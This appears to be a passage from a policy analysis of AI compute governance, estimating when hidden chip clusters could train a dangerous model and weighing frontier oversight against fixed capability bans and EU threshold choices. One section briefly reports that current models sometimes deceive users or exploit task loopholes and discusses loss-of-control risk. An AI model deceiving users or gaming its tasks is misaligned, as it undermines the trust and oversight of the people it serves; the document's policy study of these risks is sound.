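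## Working out when a dangerous run fits inside the gap

The compute a dangerous training run needs falls every year, while chips outside the scheme keep the speed they were built with. Eventually some group of those chips will be able to perform the whole run. Estimating when takes three quantities:

- *D*, the FLOP that the dangerous capability needs with today's methods
- *C*, the FLOP that the largest group of chips outside the scheme can perform in the time allowed for a run
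- *r*, the factor by which *D* falls each year.

After *t* years the capability needs *D*/*r*^*t* FLOP. Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives:

years left = ln(*D*/*C*) / ln(*r*)

A "group" here is any set of chips that one developer can use for one run, whether in one building or several. If *C* is already larger than *D*, no time is left.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives an example in which the compute needed falls threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Under the formula, a tenfold fall takes 2.1 years.

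### A worked example

Suppose *D* is 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would ban training above 10^27 FLOP. The number is only an illustration, because neither fact shows that danger begins there.

The table assumes year-long runs with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

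| H100-equivalents outside the scheme | *C* in FLOP | Years left at *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 12.3 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Most of these sizes correspond to a limit in a real method or proposal. Satellites reliably find sites with roughly 10,000 chips or more. Aguirre would require a licence for clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, and Miotti and colleagues would require one above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

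The table shows when a year-long run could start, so the finished model would arrive a year later. A group in a hurry would choose a different run length. At *r* = 10, the 10,000-chip group finishes soonest if it waits 1.3 years for better methods and then trains for five months. This produces the model after 1.7 years, compared with 1.9 years for a year-long run.

The time left also depends on the assumptions behind *C*. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in two years, with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. That is five times the table's figure for 16 chips, and using it shortens the time left from 7.8 years to 6.3 at *r* = 3.

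### A lower requirement, or a growing stock

The uncovered compute may also grow. If it grows by a factor of *h* each year, the gap between *D* and *C* narrows by a factor of *r* × *h* a year, so ln(*r* × *h*) replaces ln(*r*) in the formula. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which examines how developers with small budgets keep up, multiplies growth rates in the same way. It assumes that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so the effective compute that a fixed budget buys grows 3.9-fold a year.

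Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year as the year before, so *h* is about 1.5 for a group that keeps replacing its chips on the same budget. If smuggling and unregulated production grow as fast as the whole market, *h* is about 2.5. Each cell gives the years left at *r* = 2, 3 and 10.

| Case | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
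| *D* = 10^27, *h* = 1 | 3.0, 1.9, 0.9 | 6.3, 4.0, 1.9 | 12.3, 7.8, 3.7 |
| *D* = 10^26, *h* = 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.0, 1.9, 0.9 | 9.0, 5.7, 2.7 |
| *D* = 10^27, *h* = 1.5 | 1.9, 1.4, 0.8 | 4.0, 2.9, 1.6 | 7.8, 5.7, 3.1 |
| *D* = 10^27, *h* = 2.5 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.7, 2.2, 1.4 | 5.3, 4.2, 2.6 |

Only the ratio of *D* to *C* matters, so a tenfold lower requirement has the same effect as a group ten times larger. Growth in the uncovered stock matters most when software progress is slow. An *h* of 1.5 shortens the remaining time by 37% at *r* = 2 but only 15% at *r* = 10.

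If old chips wear out or the regulator finds them, *h* is below 1. To postpone the date indefinitely, the uncovered compute would have to shrink as fast as the requirement does, by two thirds a year at *r* = 3 and 90% a year at *r* = 10, which is far faster than ordinary retirement.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from a baseline of 1,000 chips, *D* = 10^27 and *r* = 10, which leaves 1.9 years. The range for *r* is the 80% interval Ho gives in the review for Epoch AI.

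| Input | Range | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 50 to 2 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| *D* | 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| Number of chips | 10,000 to 100 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| Length of the run | 2 years to 3 months | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| *h* | 2.5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Utilisation | 60% to 20% | 1.7 to 2.2 |

The rate of software progress affects the answer most because it scales the whole result, whereas the number of chips or the utilisation only adds or subtracts a fixed amount of time. Refining a utilisation estimate improves precision by only a few months, on a date that is uncertain by years. The rate matters less for a group that is already almost large enough. With 10,000 chips, slowing *r* from 10 to 3 adds only a year, and if *D* turns out to be 10^26, a dangerous run already fits whatever the value of *r*.

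The run length in the table depends on the rules in force. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months at recent rates of hardware and software progress. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the limit at about two years under a treaty that slows both. In a two-year run, about 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP using 8-bit numbers, or about 40,000 using 16-bit numbers. A treaty that slows progress therefore loses a little of the time it gains, because it also makes longer runs worthwhile.

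Assuming a constant *r* also ignores sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At *r* = 3, one more innovation of that size would reduce the 10,000-chip group's 1.9 years to about five weeks, and a regulator tracking the average trend would get little warning.

### Cutting compute or slowing progress

Halving the uncovered compute adds ln(2)/ln(*r*) years before a dangerous run fits inside the gap, because the compute requirement takes that long to halve. That is a year at *r* = 2 but only about three and a half months at *r* = 10. The gain is the same whether the regulator cuts the number of uncovered chips from 10,000 to 5,000 or from 100 to 50, although the second cut is probably much harder.

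Slowing software progress can add far more time. For the 1,000-chip group, reducing *r* from 10 to 3 adds 2.1 years. To gain as much time by removing chips at *r* = 10, the regulator would have to cut the group to eight chips. The two measures also reinforce each other, since each halving of compute adds twice as much time at *r* = 3 as at *r* = 10.

Parshall assumes that under a strict treaty, software would improve 1.5-fold a year and hardware 1.06-fold, while spending would grow 1.03-fold, compared with 3, 1.37 and 3.5 today. With all three rates in the formula, the 1,000-chip group has 8.9 years under the treaty and 1.6 without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because today's spending rate is that of leading AI companies, which few covert groups could match. No one has tested whether a treaty would hold software progress to 1.5-fold a year.

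Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips, because better algorithms can keep raising capabilities even when compute can't grow. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think their treaty would fail without them. Forethought argues that capping the size of training runs makes a research ban less necessary, because progress is slower when runs can't grow. Its figures imply that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP would have lowered *r* from about 3.3 to 1.9.

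Researchers could still find useful methods under a cap, because *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some innovations, such as layer normalisation, improve even small models. Slowing research is in theory more powerful than removing chips, but a regulator can't directly observe *r*, whereas it can count the chips it has removed.

### Whether the mechanism arrives in time

Equipped chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unequipped ones in frontier training. At *r* = 10, every group in the first table can start its run within 3.7 years. At *r* = 3, the 1,000-chip group has 4.0 years, which is enough only if nearly everything goes well. After 7.9 years, the only groups still too small would be those with 100 chips or fewer at *r* = 2.

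Refitting old chips could be faster. Scher and colleagues expect that developing mechanisms that can resist secret tampering by a state will take two to five years, and that refitting already-tracked chips will take another one or two. If development goes quickly, the total of three to seven years is soon enough for the 1,000-chip group at *r* = 3, but not at *r* = 10.

Even at *r* = 2, a dangerous run fits on a group of 10,000 uncovered chips within three years, so a regulator can't wait for new hardware to deal with them. It can start a census and registry immediately, then meter and inspect registered clusters before any mechanism is ready.

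Selling more chips with the mechanism doesn't change the date unless they replace chips without it, because the formula doesn't include the world's total compute.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" for each policy, the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. They don't estimate how fast the threshold falls, but they note that the urgency of their findings depends on that rate.

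The formula gives the date when a policy stops being sufficient. If a policy reliably catches every group above a certain size, *C* is the amount of computation a group just below that size can perform, and the date arrives when *D* falls to *C*. For satellite searches, the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives a *C* of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. With *D* at 10^27 FLOP, satellites alone would stop being sufficient in 11 months at *r* = 10 and in just under two years at *r* = 3.

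That assumes owners don't hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site could perform more than 10^27 FLOP in a year, so satellite monitoring may already be inadequate for this capability.

A scheme with several policies lasts longer than its weakest policy would alone, because a hidden group of chips has to escape all of them. If chip tracing could show that no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents were missing, *C* would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP even if the satellite images were poor. Improving the images would then not make the scheme last longer. Spending on detection helps most when it shrinks the largest group of chips that every existing method would miss.

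### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows *D*, so giving a single date would greatly overstate what we know. Barnett points out that developers can't predict a model's capabilities before training it, so governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return.

A regulator can use a range instead. Suppose *D* lies between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, with each factor of ten equally likely. At *r* = 10, the chance that a 1,000-chip group can perform the run is 2% today, 27% after one year, 52% after two and 77% after three. At *r* = 3, the chance after three years is 38%. The range is invented, but the calculation shows that the risk grows from the start, before the date in the table.

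Capability also increases gradually with training compute. A model trained with a third of *D* might do part of a dangerous task, or do all of it unreliably, and at *r* = 10 a group could train that model almost six months before one that uses the full *D*.

A covert project also needs people and data. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) caution in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training on large amounts of compute is a difficult engineering job and that having the chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI research, and Barnett expects that other states might notice a government recruiting the best of them. Copying known methods takes less talent than inventing new ones, so the need for skilled people would probably delay a pioneer more than a group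 that is catching up. The formula gives only the earliest date at which compute stops being the obstacle and doesn't forecast when somebody will succeed.

Progress may be slower for small groups, because some innovations save less compute in small runs. Suppose *r* is 10 until the requirement reaches 10^25 FLOP and 3 after that. The 16-chip group then has 5.6 years instead of 3.7, while the figure for 10,000 chips doesn't change. So the table's lower rows may be too pessimistic, though distillation from stronger models reduces the compute small groups need.

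Scher and Thiergart warn that automated research could raise *r* for everyone, but the increase may be limited. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining the results.

Finally, the formula applies only when a group has to train the model itself. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If somebody publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model, a group with 16 chips may be able to use it that day, whatever the values of *D* and *r*.

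## Deciding whether to guard a fixed capability or the moving frontier

Suppose regulators cannot find 1,000 H100s that are missing from a registry. If they only want to oversee the world's most capable models, they can tolerate the gap, because training such models takes far more compute than 1,000 chips can supply. But if governments have agreed that nobody may ever train a model with a particular capability, those chips will eventually be enough to break the agreement, because the compute needed to reach that capability keeps falling. A scheme's designers therefore have to choose between these aims before deciding how much missing compute to tolerate.

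One possible aim is to guard the frontier by overseeing the leading models of the day and letting the compute threshold rise with them. Another is to guard a fixed line by keeping anyone from training a model with a given dangerous capability, no matter how little compute that eventually requires.

### Why cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more groups can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the groups that spend the most improve too. They adapted the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which describes the same two effects for training data.

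Both effects come from a rise in performance at every level of spending. A developer's *i* dollars buy *H*(*i*) FLOP, which algorithms convert into a performance of *A*(*H*(*i*)). Better chips raise *H* and better algorithms raise *A*, so a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

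Pilz, Heim and Brown then describe a dangerous capability spreading through three groups. Large investors reach it first, then smaller companies, and finally individuals and academic groups. By the time smaller companies can reproduce it, the large investors may have reached a second, more dangerous capability. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread the "critical period", when governments and companies can prepare.

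The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has been worth little. A dangerous capability could have a ceiling too. If a model gives all the help someone needs to make a weapon, a follower who reaches that level has caught up completely, however much better the newest models are at other things.

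### The case for guarding the frontier

Aarne and Petrie conclude that governing "the ever-moving frontier" will probably be enough. They reason that whoever has the most compute will continue to have the most capable models, encounter new dangers first, and use those models to build countermeasures before others catch up.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, which supports the first part of this argument. The table shows how many times larger a frontier run would be than a year-long run on a hidden cluster that never grows. It starts from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the leaders are probably further ahead than the table shows.

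| Hidden H100-equivalents | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Better algorithms don't change these ratios if everyone has access to them. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, 1,000 hidden chips could match a model like Grok 4 in about 1.6 years. By then, frontier runs would use 13 times as much compute as Grok 4 did, with methods 40 times as efficient.

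However, software progress may help followers more than leaders, since catching up is easier than discovering something new. If software improved the frontier threefold a year while the compute needed to catch up fell tenfold, the lead in effective compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year. If the compute needed to catch up fell 20-fold, the lead would shrink by a quarter each year. Copying can bring a follower close to the frontier but not past it.

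Guarding the frontier also makes detection easier over time. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 40,000 H100-years. If compute grows fivefold a year, a frontier run three years later would take 5 million, and nobody could hide a site large enough for it. A search that misses small buildings would still find every project able to compete with the leaders.

Aarne and Petrie accept that some people will get small amounts of unregistered compute. If these prove dangerous, they expect the world to rely on intelligence agencies and police forces equipped with better AI. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that leading AI developers could use their models to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, these developers could run many more copies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that training thresholds are under threat because models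 can perform better by computing for longer when they answer. This also favours defenders, who have far more chips for running models than a hidden group does.

### The case for a fixed line

Having the most capable model doesn't always protect against misuse of weaker ones. A government with the world's best model may be unable to stop a pandemic that somebody started with the help of a model two years older. Similarly, Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker one.

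Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their case for a halt partly on such examples in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be "catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against". Even defences that eventually succeed may come late. For example, people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but models able to attack those systems will probably exist before then.

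Their main fear is an AI system that its developers can't control. The leaders' advantage then gives no protection, because their own model is the danger and nobody can safely use it for defence. Nor would it be enough for one careful company to shelve its model. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that others could build such a model later, as the cost falls, which greatly increases the risk that somebody eventually does.

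Scher and colleagues would therefore stop large training runs before anyone knows whether they are dangerous, since developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. This is also why they insist on finding old chips. In their words, "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever share of the world's compute those chips make up.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had earlier proposed a fixed worldwide limit on compute, modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Anthropic's position is milder. In June 2026 the company said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026).

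Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could misuse the monitoring against their own citizens. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the risks of continuing worse.

### How a halt uses up the lead

A halt removes the main reason for tolerating small hidden clusters. If frontier runs stop growing, the ratios in the table stop growing too. A hidden group can keep improving its methods, so it gets closer to the frozen frontier every year and may eventually pass it. A scheme that halts the frontier therefore has to find much smaller clusters than one that only oversees it.

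*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to absorb, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate only about six months for an American pause without China.

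Both countries' compute keeps growing during Gan's pause. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement at month 24, it needs only 5.7 months to catch up, even though the capability gap is the same as on the first day. As the pause goes on, the other country has less time to detect a breach and respond, so deterring one takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project envisages a pause of 60 months.

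Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the time is probably too short because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, while Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips sold doubles every nine. Gan's follower is also a country that keeps buying chips. A group with a fixed stock would gain on the frontier only through better methods, but those gains could still be large. If the compute needed fell threefold every year of a ten-year halt, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in total.

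A pause can also make the period after it more dangerous, because developers restart with more compute than they had when they stopped and may advance very fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a faster restart can also lower the total risk. Developers then spend less time at each dangerous stage, which may outweigh the risk of keeping existing models in use during the pause. In the paper's example, which assumes that nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, a pause that starts before month 12.8 lowers the total risk and a later one raises it. The benefit of an early pause could disappear if the danger of training grows more than in proportion to its speed.

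### Hooker's doubts about compute as a measure of risk

Everything so far assumes that training compute indicates danger well enough to base regulation on it. Hooker (2024) doubts this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Known harms such as toxic text and leaks of private training data occur in models far below either threshold.

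The comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they seem because they count parameters instead of training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B, which came out seven months later, took about a fifth as much compute, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The example still counts against a static threshold, since a fivefold saving in seven months would make one out of date.

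Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would add an index of several risk measures. A percentile threshold works well for guarding the frontier because it always selects the leading models. It would not guard a fixed capability, because if a group reproduced last year's most dangerous model, that model would fall below this year's threshold.

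Heim and Koessler wrote partly in reply to Hooker, and they concede much of Hooker's argument. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They defend thresholds only as a first filter, and other regulators use thresholds this way too. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment, and the EU gives online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users there.

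A crude filter is acceptable when a false alarm does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument for registering large models with the government, and says that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate AI systems well themselves. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Mertens and colleagues later found that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, which is consistent with this.

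Thresholds may also change what developers do. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute, which speeds up the trend that makes thresholds less effective. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute without better methods gets a weaker model, and they would count better methods as ordinary progress. This answer seems sufficient for a reporting duty, because companies already save a great deal of money by using compute efficiently. A ban would give them a much stronger motive to cut compute.

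Heim and Koessler's defence doesn't extend to a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, but proposals for a halt use it that way. Scher and colleagues accept that use because they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

### Mueller's objection that AI is ordinary computing

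Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, rejects the idea that AI is a separate thing to govern. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes AI as a label for applications of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. Governing AI would then require controlling chips, cloud companies, software and data together, which Mueller thinks would either be infeasible or concentrate power to an extraordinary degree. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* uses three case studies to argue that large-scale machine learning has existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same public concerns then.

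The objection has little force against rules for the largest training runs. These runs use specialised chips that make up a tiny fraction of world chip production and mostly sit in buildings that outsiders can find, so a regulator can oversee those runs and leave nearly all other computing alone.

Mueller's objection is much stronger against a fixed line, because such a line would eventually cover ordinary computers if the compute needed keeps falling. Scher and colleagues agree that home computers would eventually become dangerous at the present rate. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and say that doing so would be wrong even if it worked. They conclude that governments must restrict research before that point, whereas Mueller would reject the line itself.

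The Internet Governance Project also doubts that a pause is enforceable. Even if violations could be detected reliably, it sees no way for complying governments to force a large and powerful state to stop. Gan in effect replies that rivals have agreed to limits before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear arms, and that an agreement can last as long as each side has time to respond to a breach. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be able to pressure all other countries. Neither answer helps if the United States or China refuses to join.

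### Regulating companies, testing models and building resilience

A regulator can regulate companies by what they spend or earn instead of by compute. California's law already does this in part, since its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The leading companies are easy to identify. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A rule for such a company can cover its security, its internal use of AI, and all its models, including small ones distilled from large ones. This approach helps guard the moving frontier but adds almost nothing to guarding a fixed capability, because a covert project doesn't disclose its spending or revenue.

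Testing what models can do measures the danger more directly. But somebody has to hand over the model, and Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after release. Tests therefore work best on models from companies the regulator already supervises.

Resilience means making an attack harder to carry out or less damaging. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can control laboratory equipment. These measures work whether the attacker's model came from a well-known company or an undeclared data centre, which makes resilience the only alternative here that covers chips nobody has found.

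Some kinds of resilience have their own dangers. An automatic defence against hacking may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a human, and protecting people from manipulation by AI may require reading their private messages. AI companies also have little commercial reason to build defences for everyone else, so governments may have to pay for them.

### Whether defence keeps pace

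The best recent evidence comes from hacking, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. Since anyone can download an open-weight model, defenders have roughly half a year after a capability first appears before it spreads to people who could never have trained it. A software company can fix a flaw much faster than that, but legislation takes far longer. The Chip Security Act, for example, would take about two and a half years to go from introduction to its first compulsory mechanisms.

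Compute thresholds are less useful against biological risks, whichever aim a regulator chooses. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, or roughly three days on one H100. Pilz, Heim and Brown think similar tools could help develop biological weapons. No threshold aimed at general-purpose models would catch a tool that small, so regulators would need screening and laboratory controls for this risk.

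No general rule favours attack or defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite a review of military cases by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that the balance varied widely as both sides invested more. Aarne and Petrie's optimism may therefore hold for software flaws but not for pathogens.

### Misuse or loss of control

If the danger is misuse, the access effect matters most, because each additional group that gains a capability might include someone who wants to do harm, and a lead of a year or two can be very valuable. If the danger is loss of control, the most capable models are the threat. Oversight of the leaders is necessary for either aim, but it is sufficient only if the leaders can learn to control such models before others can build them.

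Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes deceive users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of responding researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. Mueller argues in *The Myth of AGI* that such fears rest on fallacies, and the Internet Governance Project notes that the catastrophes people warned of in 2023 haven't happened.

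Misbehaviour in today's models is good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but weaker evidence that a future model would seize power. Three years without a catastrophe is little evidence that more capable future systems would be safe.

### Whether the frontier keeps moving

The case for guarding the frontier depends on a growing lead, but growth in training compute may slow even without a treaty. Frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest a run can be and still be worthwhile, by around 2027. If developers don't make up for this with more chips, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

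The leading companies have also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold most of the supply. If training compute then grew only 2.5-fold a year, the lead over a fixed cluster of 1,000 chips would be 625-fold after three years, instead of 5,000-fold. But if the hidden compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, through smuggling or unregulated production, the lead would stay at 40-fold.

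A regulator who guards the frontier should track the frontier's lead over small clusters as well as the size of the largest runs. If that lead stops growing, small clusters matter more than the original plan assumed, and there is less time to build defences.

Governments can also pursue the two aims for different capabilities. Overseeing the frontier seems reasonable for hacking, because people can repair flaws and frontier models help find them. A fixed line is easier to justify for a capability with no adequate defence, but it will last only as long as governments can shrink the hidden compute or slow the research that makes small clusters sufficient. If the fear is loss of control, development can continue up to a line set above today's frontier, but must halt if the line is at or below that frontier.

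## Choosing thresholds, cluster limits and other rules

After choosing an aim, a government has to turn it into numbers, and the compute threshold is the hardest to get right. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading models has to raise the threshold each year, because the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Catching every model with a given capability requires lowering the threshold instead, since the compute needed for that capability falls, perhaps tenfold a year. The table starts both thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

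| Years from now | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that follows a fixed capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 50 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^24 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 10^23 | 125,000 |

If the regulator leaves the threshold at 10^26, after three years it will be 125 times too low for the first aim and 1,000 times too high for the second. No single threshold can serve both aims, but a law can set more than one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes an American proposal from 2024 with two tiers. Developers of smaller models would register them and run benchmark tests, while developers of larger ones would need a safety plan and a permit.

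A law can also set lower thresholds for particular subjects. The revoked American executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Even that lower threshold would have missed AlphaFold, which was trained with about 10^20 FLOP.

### The European Commission's slow review

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might require a change, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, which is a reason to lower it. But the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the growing compute used for those models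 is a reason to raise it.

Political pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief EU governments that September.

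An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July. The Act's scientific panel met on 23 November to plan its work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* doesn't list the threshold among the topics.

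In the seventeen months since Bertuzzi's report, the compute needed for a fixed capability would have fallen almost 5-fold at a rate of 3-fold a year, and 26-fold at a rate of 10-fold a year. A review this slow can still work for a threshold meant to follow the frontier, because delay mostly causes extra paperwork, but it is far too slow for a threshold meant to catch a particular capability.

### How many models each threshold would catch

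*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the best forecast of that paperwork. Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest model used about 90% of training compute.

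| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run to date | not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

The first two rows count all models released so far, while the third counts new models each year. If the number above 10^25 FLOP is growing at a steady rate from 30 towards 165, it is about 65 today. This is an interpolation, but it fits Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

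These figures are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover. Kumar and Manning include models that nobody offers in Europe and exclude modified versions of existing models, which the Act sometimes covers. Their database also omits many obscure models.

Still, the forecast shows that a single increase would achieve little. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. That would halve the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028, to 81. By interpolation, 81 models would exceed the present threshold by mid-2027, so the increase would delay reaching that number by about a year and a half.

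Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. With 165 models, each person would be responsible for four or five. Under the relative threshold, there would be about two people for each new model. The code of practice for these models was written for only 5 to 15 companies, according to *AI Act Documents*, a page on a website about the law. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews, because tracking a specific capability by its compute gets harder as algorithms improve.

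### Four ways to keep a threshold current

| Method | What it helps with | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Lets developers plan, but closes neither gap for long | A caseload that grows every year | Staff spend most of their time on unremarkable models |
| Scheduled cuts | The falling compute requirement | More small developers come under the rule, even if progress stalls | A model below the threshold passes a test for the dangerous capability |
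| Regular review | Either trend, if the regulator acts quickly | Expert staff, lobbying and delay | The requirement falls further between reviews than the regulator allowed for |
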